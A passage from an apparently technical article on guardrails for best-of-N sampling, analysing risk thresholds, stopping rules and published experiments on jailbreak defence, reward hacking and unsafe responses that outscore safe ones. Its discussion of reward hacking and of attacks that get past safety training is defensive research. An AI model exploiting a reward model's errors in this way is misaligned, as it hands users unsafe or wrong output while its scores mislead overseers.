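Because the risk threshold rises with the number of draws, a response that passes early can fail later. With Rho and Lee's numbers, the threshold is 0.599 after 16 draws and 0.748 after 32. A response that scores 0.65 passes at 16 draws, but if the system keeps sampling and finds nothing better, it has to withhold that response at 32. Using the threshold for the full budget at every check avoids this. If the operator sets the risk threshold with labelled winners instead, those winners should come from the complete procedure,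 because the cost rule affects which response wins.

Server speed should affect only the cost threshold. On a busy server, the system would then accept a less impressive response or use the fallback sooner, but it would not deliver anything riskier. Jacobson and colleagues warn that quality will still vary with the time of a request, which matters to operators who want to treat users equally.

### When to give up on a prompt

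If no response has passed yet, what matters is the chance q that the next one will. Let V be the value of delivering a passing response instead of the fallback, after allowing for the price of a possible failure. Another draw is worth its cost if

q × V > c

If a delivered answer is worth 50 draws, the system should give up when q falls below 2%.

The system can estimate q from its failures. Suppose that, before the first draw, every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This assumption is called a uniform prior. The probability of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all values of q, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n failures followed by a success is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next draw succeeds after n failures:

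P(next response passes) = 1/(n + 2)

The estimate falls from 10% after 8 failures to 2% after 48. Each failure lowers it, so once a draw isn't worth making, later draws won't be either.

A uniform prior is a poor description of most traffic, because it treats a prompt that the model can never answer as very unlikely. The operator can do better with the acceptance rates from the diagnostic test of plain best-of-N. In an earlier example, 900 of 1,000 prompts had a 30% chance of an acceptable response and the other 100 had none. Suppose that all acceptable responses pass and no others do. After n failures, the chance that the next response passes is

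0.3 × (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1)

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Estimate from the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 17% | 21% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 14 | 6% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 3% | under 0.01% |

With the better estimate, the system stops after 14 failures instead of 48. It abandons about 6 of the 900 answerable prompts and saves 34 draws on each of the 100 impossible ones.

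Giving up early also reduces false acceptances. If the reward model wrongly passes 1% of unacceptable responses, as before, the chance of at least one false pass on an impossible prompt is 13% with 14 draws and 38% with 48.

When a system samples in batches, the decision to continue depends on the chance that at least one response in the next batch passes. Under the uniform prior, this chance is b/(n + b + 1) after n failures, for a batch of b responses. After a failed batch of 16, another 16 would have a 48% chance of success under this prior, but only 2.9% under the better estimate from the example. If a delivered answer is worth 50 draws, the 48% chance justifies another batch, but at 2.9% the system should use the fallback.

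The scores of the failed responses contain more information than a count of them. Suppose eight responses have an average score of −0.2 with a spread of 0.6, and the risk threshold is 0.75. If the scores are roughly normal, about 6% of further responses should pass. With an average of −1.5 and the same spread, fewer than one in ten thousand should pass, so the system can stop sampling after the first batch. BEACON can stop for a similar reason when all the scores are low and close together, although it still returns the best response. Eight scores don't predict rare events well, so an operator should test such a rule on stored responses before relying on it.

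When a user asks again, the system should count the earlier draws towards the same budget. If a "try again" button starts a new loop with a fresh budget, each attempt has its own chance of a false pass. At a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one false pass. Keeping a single budget, and sending the user to a human agent when it runs out, holds the chance at the level the operator chose.

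## How far the guardrail reduced failures in tests

In Rho and Lee's test on film reviews, their guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. It also returned nothing for 44% of prompts, and most of the responses it withheld were acceptable.

### The film review experiment

The language model had to continue a film review in a positive tone. Rho and Lee built both the generator and the reward model from Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned the generator on 10,000 positive reviews from the film website IMDB, training it to write the rest of each review from the first 21 tokens (words or parts of words).

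The reward model's training data came from the openings of 12,000 negative reviews, each of which the generator continued twice. A review that starts by calling the film a waste of money is hard to continue in a positive tone, so many of these prompts were probably hard.

Rho and Lee used a sentiment classifier developed for tweets, rather than human labellers, to determine each continuation's true score. They set the score to 2(P − 0.5), where P is the classifier's probability that the continuation was positive, so scores run from −1 to 1. A continuation was acceptable if its true score was above zero, meaning that the classifier rated it more likely than not to be positive.

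Rho and Lee simulated labellers' choices between the two continuations and "none of these" by adding Gumbel noise to the true scores. The noise was large compared with the scores. A simulated labeller choosing between "none" and a single continuation would accept the continuation 73% of the time if it had the highest possible score, and 27% of the time if it had the lowest. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these noisy choices.

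### What the 70% measures

False acceptances rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with best-of-32. Rho and Lee attribute the rise to hard prompts, but their counts cover all the test prompts and don't separate out the hard ones.

The guardrail drew up to two batches of 16 responses, with thresholds of 0.599 and 0.748. Rho and Lee compared it with a version of best-of-32 that counts a winner as accepted only if it scores above zero. Plain best-of-32 has no such threshold and would deliver every winner. The table shows the two versions of best-of-32 separately, using Rho and Lee's counts.

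| | Plain best-of-32 | Best-of-32, threshold at zero | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, delivered | 1,613 | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, delivered | 387 | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, withheld | 0 | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, withheld | 0 | 177 | 336 |
| Delivery rate | 100% | 87% | 56% |
| Unacceptable share of delivered responses | 19.4% | 12.0% | 5.6% |

False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, a 70% reduction, but part of that comes from answering fewer prompts. If an operator had randomly withheld responses that passed the zero threshold until the delivery rate fell to 56%, about 134 false acceptances would have remained. That alone would have achieved about half of the reduction. The guardrail did much better, so its scores did identify many of the bad responses.

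The share of delivered responses that were unacceptable fell from 12.0% to 5.6%, a reduction of 53%. With samples of this size, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

Compared with plain best-of-32, the guardrail reduced unacceptable deliveries by 84%, from 387 to 63. An operator who currently uses no threshold would see a reduction closer to this one, though much of it would come from the zero threshold alone.

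### The price in good responses

With a threshold of zero, the guardrail stopped 177 unacceptable responses and withheld 74 acceptable ones, a ratio of more than two to one. With higher thresholds, it stopped another 147 unacceptable responses but delivered 486 fewer acceptable ones, a loss of 3.3 acceptable responses for each additional unacceptable one stopped. The higher thresholds make sense only if one unacceptable response does more harm than three or four missing answers.

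Recall, the share of acceptable winners that the system delivers, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. In the support chatbot example, the guardrail would send customers to a human agent in about a third of the cases where the chatbot had already found a good reply.

Rho and Lee describe the loss of quality as negligible because the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average almost certainly includes the winning response to every prompt, whether or not the guardrail delivered it. An average over delivered responses alone should have risen, because 94% of them were acceptable, compared with 80% of all winners. The small fall shows that stopping early gave slightly worse winners, but it doesn't account for the 884 of 2,000 cases left without an answer.

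Some of the false rejections would have happened even with a perfect reward model. A true score of 0.748 corresponds to an 87% probability of positive sentiment, but the test counted anything above 50% as acceptable. With a perfect reward model, the guardrail would therefore withhold a continuation that the classifier rated 80% likely to be positive, and the test would count this as an error. The high threshold leaves a margin for the reward model's mistakes, but the guardrail also rejects acceptable responses that fall inside that margin.

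A threshold between zero and 0.748 might have stopped many of the same bad responses with smaller losses. Rho and Lee's table includes only those two values, so it doesn't show where the losses start to outweigh the gains.

Rho and Lee also write that they tested 1,000 prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000, and they don't explain the difference. They may have run each method twice on the same prompts. They report that 54.1% of unacceptable winners passed the zero threshold, while the counts give 54.3%, and averaging two runs could explain that gap. If so, the percentages above would stay the same, but the uncertainty would be larger, because 2,000 results from 1,000 prompts contain less information than results from 2,000 different prompts.

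### Computation and waiting time

The guardrail can save computation only on prompts where it stops after the first batch. It withheld a response in 884 cases, and each of those used all 32 draws. Even if every delivered response came from the first batch, the average would be

(884 × 32 + 1,116 × 16) / 2,000 = 23.1 draws

The guardrail therefore used at most 28% fewer draws than best-of-32.

The withholding rate also gives a lower limit on the saving. Let f be the chance that the first batch for a prompt contains no passing response. The second batch faces a higher threshold, so its chance of failing is at least f, and the chance that both fail is at least f². The average of f² across prompts is therefore at most the withholding rate of 44.2%, so the average of f is at most √0.442, or 66%. This means the second batch runs for at most 66% of prompts, and the average is at most 26.6 draws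 per prompt. The guardrail saved between 17% and 28% of draws, assuming the draws are independent.

The guardrail generated fewer responses per prompt than best-of-32 with a zero threshold, but it also answered far fewer prompts. It therefore generated between 44 and 51 responses for each acceptable one it delivered, compared with 42 for best-of-32.

The accelerator setting, with its threshold at zero, saved computation. Rho and Lee measured an average time of 6.16 seconds, compared with 7.98 seconds for best-of-32, and found that two batches of 16 were the fastest of the settings they tried. The accelerator returned 1,510 acceptable responses and 225 unacceptable ones. That is 15 more false acceptances than best-of-32 with a zero threshold, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

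The same calculation as before shows that the accelerator used 32% to 43% fewer draws, but it reduced the running time by only 23%. A batch of 16 must therefore have taken more than half as long as a batch of 32. If both batches for a prompt took equally long, each batch of 16 took between 4.5 and 5.4 seconds.

Rho and Lee expect the guardrail to be slightly slower than the accelerator. It needs the second batch more often, and with these batch times it would take between 6.5 and 9.1 seconds on average. Best-of-32's time on the same hardware falls within that range, so the guardrail could be faster or slower. An operator who wants it for speed as well as reliability would have to measure its speed.

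### The threshold did the work

The same loop produced 225 false acceptances with the threshold at zero and 63 with the higher thresholds. Sampling in batches did not by itself make the output more reliable.

A simpler design would draw all 32 responses at once and apply the 0.748 threshold to the highest-scoring one. It would probably deliver fewer answers and let fewer bad responses through, because it lacks the loop's earlier, lower threshold. The loop's early exit saves 17% to 28% of draws, but Rho and Lee's table does not include the simpler design, so the number of false acceptances the early exit adds is unknown.

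The table also omits the guardrail that needs the least computation, a single response with a threshold. With the threshold at zero, one response per prompt gave 104 false acceptances, half as many as best-of-32, and used about 1/32 of the computation. The best-of-N guardrail's 63 false acceptances are 39% fewer than that. A stricter threshold could have brought the single-response count down to 63 as well.

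Drawing more responses should still help the system deliver acceptable ones, since a larger sample is more likely to contain one. A test could measure this benefit by setting both systems to the same rate of false acceptances and comparing how many good answers each delivers. Without that comparison, the experiment supports raising the threshold more strongly than it supports drawing 32 responses.

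### Why the same step can cost much less elsewhere

Rho and Lee's guardrail rejected many good responses because the reward model's scores for good and bad responses overlapped heavily. A threshold can work better when the scores overlap less, as in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), which tested whether a model rejects a menu of possible answers if the right one isn't on it. On arithmetic questions, the model originally rejected only 7% of the menus that lacked the right answer. A threshold chosen on separate development questions raised this to 79%, while accuracy on menus that contained the answer fell only from 99% to 97%.

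Balanced accuracy puts the two experiments on one scale. It averages how often the system accepts when it should and how often it rejects when it should.

| | Accepts correctly | Rejects correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic menus, original | 99% | 7% | 53% |
| Arithmetic menus, tuned threshold | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Film reviews, threshold at zero | 95% | 46% | 71% |
| Film reviews, guardrail | 66% | 84% | 75% |

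For the menus, an acceptance counts as correct only if the answer picked is also right. The tuned threshold raised balanced accuracy by 35 points, and the guardrail raised it by about 4. The guardrail lost most of its gain from rejecting bad reviews by also rejecting good ones.

In another format, the model judged each arithmetic answer true or false separately. The original threshold had been too low, and raising it improved results both when the right answer was present, from 61% to 86%, and when it was missing, from 27% to 90%. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* also reports that the trade-off varied by task, and checking arithmetic is a much narrower job than judging free text, so an operator can't assume that either result will apply to a support chatbot. The trade-off depends on how much the scores of good and bad winning responses overlap, which the operator can see by plotting the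 scores for a labelled sample.

### How far the film review result carries over

The experiment was easier than real use in several ways. The label noise had exactly the distribution that the reward model assumes. All the simulated labellers were equally strict. The same classifier generated the training labels and decided which test responses were acceptable, so the experiment didn't include any gap between what labellers approve and what users need.

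Sentiment is also easy to judge. Words such as "wonderful" and "boring" reveal most of it, and a small model can learn them from a few thousand examples. But whether a support reply states the refund policy correctly depends on facts outside the reply, so a reward model for that task could make more mistakes, possibly concentrated on particular topics.

The test was also harder because the labels were very noisy and the reward model, which had 270 million parameters, had only 10,000 of them to learn from. A larger model with cleaner labels might separate good responses from bad ones much better, so an operator could stop as many failures while withholding fewer good answers. Fewer prompts would be hard for a stronger generator, so the guardrail would have fewer failures to prevent.

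These differences have opposite effects, so the 53% reduction per delivered response does not predict results for other systems. A more informative test would use human labels and a larger generator, with the delivery rate given alongside every failure count.

### Best-of-N on harmful requests

Guardrails are well suited to harmful requests, because the right answer is often a refusal. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how far extra sampling reduces harmful responses when an attacker tries to get around a model's safety training. They attacked Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, with harmful prompts from two sets, Ai2 Refusals (200 prompts) and HEx-PHI. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, scored the sampled responses.

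The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful response under best-of-32 and under three search methods that used about the same amount of computation.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Best-of-32 cut harmful responses by 57% on the first set and 35% on the second, without withholding any responses. If every HEx-PHI prompt had the same 10.3% chance of a safe response, only 3% of prompts would produce 32 harmful responses in a row, but the actual failure rate was 58.2%. Either many prompts almost never produced a safe response, or Llama Guard often ranked a harmful response above a safe one. The published rates don't show which, but labelling all 32 candidates for a sample of prompts would.

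Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search build a response in steps and score several continuations at each step. They often beat best-of-N on reasoning problems, but they did worse here because each score requires another call to the safety classifier. In a smaller test, Qiu and colleagues raised the number of continuations that beam search considered from two to four. Harmful responses fell from 78% to 56%, but computation rose by a factor of 2.6. Best-of-N reached about 50% with less computation than either version. The rates in that test are consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

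Saffron-1 makes fewer calls to its reward model, which predicts a safety score for every possible next token in one call instead of scoring each continuation separately. Qiu and colleagues trained the reward model to imitate Llama Guard's scores on 4 million partial responses. Because the model can give arbitrary scores to tokens that never appeared in its training data, the search excludes those tokens. The search also reuses computation between candidates that begin with the same words. Saffron-1 needed roughly 60 trillion arithmetic operations to bring the rate of harmful responses down to about 40%, compared with 190 trillion for the strongest alternative.

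Best-of-N works only if one of the complete responses happens to be safe, whereas a search can steer a response towards safety while the model is writing it. Search could therefore help most on hard prompts, where almost all independent draws fail.

More computation continued to reduce failures, but slowly. Saffron-1's search width is the number of partial responses it keeps at each step. On HEx-PHI, the rate of harmful responses fell from 82.7% at a width of 1 to 55.8% at 8, 38.2% at 32 and 33.6% at 64. Each doubling of the width removed about 14% of the remaining failures on average. If that trend continued, reaching 5% would take nearly 13 more doublings, or a search several thousand times as wide.

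A threshold could reduce harmful responses more than Saffron-1 did, with much less computation. If it caught only half of the harmful responses that best-of-32 selected on HEx-PHI, the rate of harmful responses would fall from 58.2% to 29.1%, which is lower than Saffron-1 reached at its greatest width. Qiu and colleagues did not test a threshold, and all of their methods return a response to every prompt, even when every candidate looks harmful.

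A threshold would have almost no downside on these prompts, because a stock refusal is an acceptable fallback for a harmful request. But it would also lead to refusals of ordinary requests that the classifier wrongly scores as unsafe. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so an operator would have to run the same threshold on normal traffic to find out how many ordinary users would be refused.

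If the threshold were applied to Saffron-1's predicted scores, prediction errors could put a borderline response on the wrong side of it. Most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's own score on a scale from −10 to 10, which is accurate enough to guide a search. Scoring the finished response once with Llama Guard would avoid this problem and add only one call.

Two features of the test make the absolute rates hard to interpret. Responses were at most 32 tokens long, about two dozen words, so a response that would have become harmful after that point would have counted as safe. Qiu and colleagues also don't name the judge that decided which responses were harmful. If it was the same Llama Guard model that selected the responses, it would have missed many of the harmful ones it had wrongly selected, and the true rates would be higher than reported.

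## Guard against unacceptable responses that score highest

A threshold can't stop an unacceptable response that scores above it. On a hard prompt, such a response is selected because none of the other responses drawn is better. On other prompts, the reward model can score it above good responses. Drawing more responses makes this more likely, since the highest of many scores tends to go to a response that the reward model has overrated. Economists call the same problem the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

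### When a higher score means a worse response

In best-of-N sampling, reward hacking means selecting responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The usual sign is that the selected response's score keeps rising with N while its true quality peaks and then falls.

Suppose a response's true quality, from 0 to 1, equals the percentile of its score, except that the highest-scoring 2% of responses have a true quality of 0. The highest-scoring of N responses then has an average percentile of N/(N + 1) and an average true quality of N/(N + 1) × 0.98^(N + 1).

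| N | Average score percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

Seven responses are much better than one, but 32 are hardly better than one and 100 are far worse.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured a similar fall on real problems. They drew up to 512 answers to each problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used an open reward model called OASST to pick one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

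*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) presents a theorem that, as N grows, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. If quality changes direction at most once, an operator who sees it rise and then fall knows that a larger N will only make it worse.

They state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the good responses to a prompt are those with scores between the 50th and 80th percentiles, plus the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-N returns a good one is 30% at N = 1, 39% at N = 2, 3% at N = 20 and 63% at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The result holds for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That is plausible when a reward model's errors cluster at the top of its range, but an operator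 should check it on labelled responses.

Khalaf and colleagues also offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the turning point from responses with both a reward-model score and a measure of true quality. Let r(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u. The best N satisfies

∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N − 1) du = 0, integrated from u = 0 to u = 1

The left side is the rate at which average true quality changes with N, so it is zero at the peak. In the example above, the solution is 6.6, which rounds to 7.

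The measure of true quality has to come from people or from a judge too expensive to run on every response. An operator who has already plotted failures against N from a labelled pool can find the best N on that plot. Either way, the choice of N depends on a few labels on the highest-scoring responses. In the example, 100 labelled responses would include only about two of the worthless ones.

### Filter with one model and rank with another

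Wachi and colleagues analyse how errors combine when a safety model filters the responses and a separate reward model ranks the rest. They call it safety hacking when the selected response passes the safety model but is unsafe. The safety model first passes some unsafe responses by mistake, and the reward model can then make the problem worse by ranking them highest.

The support chatbot's filter might catch most promises of credits that the company doesn't offer but miss a few with unusual wording. A reward model trained on helpfulness might then score one of those missed promises above every honest answer, and the chatbot would send it.

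Suppose 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. The system returns an unsafe response whenever at least one of these is among the N drawn, even if many of the others are safe. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at N = 100 and over 99% at N = 500.

In practice, the scores of safe and unsafe responses overlap. Let A(t) be the chance that a single response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the same chance for an unsafe response. An unsafe response must win if at least one scores above t and no safe one does. The probability of an unsafe selection is therefore at least

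(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

If A(t) is 0.1% and B(t) is 1%, this is 57% at N = 100.

As N grows, the winning response tends to have a higher score, so whether it is safe depends on which kind of response is more common at the very top. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting an unsafe response approaches 100% if t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe responses above t, N × A(t), shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N × B(t), grows without limit.

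You can't tell from the filter's average accuracy whether this condition holds. Even if only 0.1% of responses are unsafe ones that pass the filter and outscore the safe ones, best-of-N has a 95% chance of selecting an unsafe response after about 3,000 draws.

A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows that sampling more responses can make an unsafe winner more likely when the reward model's errors are larger for unsafe responses. Of the sampled responses, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. Safe responses had a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's random errors had a spread of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The share of winning responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When both spreads were 0.2, the share fell to zero by N = 32.

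Few guardrails would draw thousands of responses. At N = 32, a calculation with the same settings and the wider spread for unsafe responses gives about a 6% chance that the selected response is unsafe. That is far from certain, but more than double the chance with a single response.

### How much the choice of ranking model matters

Wachi and colleagues also tested a real pipeline on 714 harmful requests from three public collections. For each request, they generated 256 responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept those that Llama Guard gave at least a 95% chance of being safe, and ranked them with a reward model called Beaver. They used a classifier from HarmBench, a project that tests models on harmful requests, to judge which top-ranked responses were actually unsafe. They then reranked the same responses with a different reward model, Skywork.

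An unsafe response is selected when no safe response passes the filter, or when at least one does but the reward model ranks an unsafe one higher. The table shows how often each happened, as a share of the cases where at least one response passed. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
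| A safe response lost | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe selections | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more responses nearly always produced a safe candidate. A reward model that always ranked safe responses first would have cut unsafe selections from 9.1% to 1.6%. Skywork achieved a small part of that reduction, while Beaver raised the rate above 9.1%. Beaver comes from a project that trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, so it may give high scores to detailed answers to harmful requests.

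Unsafe selections with Beaver also increased with N when Wachi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, from 12.1% to 14.8% of the cases in which the filter accepted at least one response. The share of cases in which it rejected every response fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so unsafe selections rose more steeply as a share of all prompts, from roughly 10% to 15%.

The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test also covers only harmful requests, where a helpful-sounding response is often the unsafe one. The effect could be smaller for a support chatbot, or similar if its reward model gives high scores to generous promises.

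An operator can make the same split with a labelled pool of responses. If unacceptable responses often outscore safe ones, the system needs a better ranking model or one of the remedies below.

### The same problem in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N selection on simulated robot arms. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements, proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator served as the verifier and predicted the outcome of each. The robot carried out the movement with the highest score, which gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task.

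Khattar and colleagues tested 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty and ran each of the 60 combinations ten times. They put errors only into the verifier. One version had object positions wrong by about 10 centimetres in each direction, and two others underestimated or overestimated how strongly the arm responded to commands.

| | Task completed safely | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
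| N = 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| N = 75, average of the three faulty verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |

With a faulty verifier, drawing more movements still helped slightly on average, but it achieved only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

More sampling made results worse in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with a verifier that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%, with 50 runs per setting. With 90 runs, safe completion fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so the findings show that reversals can happen but don't establish how common they are. The verifier's average score for the chosen movements also fell between N = 30 and N = 75 in this group, so it isn't a clear case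 of scores rising while results get worse.

A frying-pan task is a clearer case. When the verifier misjudged object positions, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while an accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

Khattar and colleagues also applied a filter-then-rank rule to stored decisions from 400 runs with the position errors. The rule dropped every movement that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one that made the most progress. It chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter rule using the same predictions could not have caught these, because the verifier predicted no violation for any of them.

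Part of that rise may instead come from difficult situations that the five-candidate count left out. With five candidates, no movement looked safe at 268 decisions, so the rule chose nothing and the count excluded them. With 75 candidates, at least one movement always looked safe, so every decision was counted.

### Draw fewer responses or soften the choice

Capping N is the remedy that takes the least computation. In Yu and colleagues' school mathematics test, stopping at the best N would have kept accuracy at 79.3% instead of letting it fall to 71.5%. But the best N varies with the prompt and the reward model, and when acceptable responses are rare, a low cap leaves fewer chances to find one.

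Soft best-of-N keeps a large N but chooses the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores:

P(i) = exp(β · r_i) / Σ exp(β · r_j)

Here r_i is the score of response i, and the sum runs over all N responses. At β = 0 every response has the same chance of being chosen, and as β grows the method approaches plain best-of-N. With β = 1, three responses that score 2, 1 and 0 are chosen 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

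When scores are converted to percentiles between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N can't make any response more than e^β times as likely as it is in a single draw, however large N is. Suppose again that 1% of responses are unsafe and outscore every safe one. With β = 2, soft best-of-N returns an unsafe response at most 7.4% of the time, compared with 63% for plain best-of-100. The same limit applies to rare excellent responses, so with a low β they are often drawn but not selected.

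Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, find in theory and experiments that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the scores run opposite to true quality only among the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N. In a separate test with trained reward models, some models' scores conflicted with true quality at every N. For those models, the best β was zero, which means ignoring the reward model.

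The robot tests showed modest gains. At N = 75, with a verifier that underestimated the arm's response, the best soft setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. Results were similar when the verifier overestimated the response and weaker with errors in object positions. No single β was best throughout. With 600 runs per setting, differences of this size could be due to chance.

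In a guardrail, the random choice must not override the acceptability threshold. The system can choose only among responses that pass, or it can choose first and withhold the response if it fails. Choosing among responses that pass delivers more answers, but choosing first keeps the standard conformal rule valid, because raising the threshold can't change which response the system chooses.

### Penalise unfamiliar responses

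A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from. Yu and colleagues propose a remedy they call caution, which lowers the scores of responses that look unusual. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network's predictions are less accurate on unusual responses, and the system subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the score. Training requires prompts but no human labels, and the check takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

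The table shows accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. The small network learned only from the school mathematics problems.

| Ranked by | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Familiarity | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

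On school mathematics, the combined score was best, and at N = 512 it beat the reward model by 9.6 points. An operator who knew the best N could have recovered 7.8 of those points by capping N. On the other two sets, adding the reward model's scores to familiarity gave worse results than familiarity alone. Even with the penalty, the combined score lost 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

The size of the penalty also matters. On school mathematics at N = 512, accuracy was 72.5% when familiarity had 20% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%.

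Typical responses aren't always acceptable. If the support chatbot answers every late-delivery complaint by promising a credit that doesn't exist, that promise is its most typical response, and the penalty won't lower its score. The penalty works best when the language model usually answers well and the reward model makes its worst errors on atypical responses.

### Stay close to the responses that passed

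Regularised sampling limits how far the final choice can depart from a random pick among the responses that pass the filter. In the version that Wachi and colleagues study, each passing response gets a weight of

max{(score − λ) / β, 0}

where the system sets λ so that the weights average 1. A larger β spreads the choice more evenly, the opposite of its role in soft best-of-N. For three responses that score 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1, λ is 0 and the weights are 2, 1 and 0. The first response then wins two thirds of the time, the second one third, and the last never.

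This method comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on N. Let κ be the unsafe share of the responses that pass the filter, and let R be the range of the scores after clipping extreme values. The probability of an unsafe selection is at most

κ + √((R/β) · κ · (1 − κ))

In the simulation above, κ was 2.5% and R/β was 4, so the limit was 34%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% even at N = 8,192, where plain selection almost always picked an unsafe response.

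On the harmful requests, the method selected fewer unsafe responses than plain selection with Beaver, but more with Skywork. With Skywork at N = 256, 8.7% of its selections were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Regularisation pulls the result towards a random pick from the responses that pass, which was unsafe about 9% of the time in this test. This helps when the reward model tends to rank unsafe responses above safe ones, and hurts when it tends to do the opposite. An operator can find out which applies by comparing the failure rate of the top-ranked responses with that of randomly chosen passing ones.

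Theorists also disagree about whether plain best-of-N needs regularising. Earlier work found that it can fall short of the best possible method even with a well-chosen N, and recommended a regularised version. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this conclusion depends on how one measures success and the reward model's errors. The earlier work measured success by average true reward and the reward model's errors by the squared error in its scores. Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate, which is the chance that the returned response is better than a fresh one from the same model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's errors by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order.

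By these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, while the earlier regularised version can be arbitrarily worse than a new one they propose. Too large an N can still lead to reward hacking, which the new version prevents. The new version penalises a selection method only for making responses more than M times as likely as the language model does. With M = 10, for example, if the model generates a response in 1% of draws, a method could return it up to 10% of the time without a penalty.

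Win rate can mislead an operator, because a response to a hard prompt can beat most alternatives and still be unacceptable. But if all that matters is whether a response is acceptable, the win rate rises and falls with the share of acceptable responses. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier theory also found tuned best-of-N optimal in that case. An operator therefore has good reason to tune N before adding a more complicated method.

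### Put a price on harm

Instead of filtering first and ranking afterwards, a system can rank responses by a single score that combines both aims:

combined score = reward − λ × cost

The reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm, so λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) choose λ to keep the average cost within a set limit, using 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each. In their model of the problem, raising λ never raises the average cost, so a simple search finds the lowest λ that meets the limit.

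The table shows their results for best-of-20 with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. Lower costs are safer.

| Cost budget | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Not achievable | |

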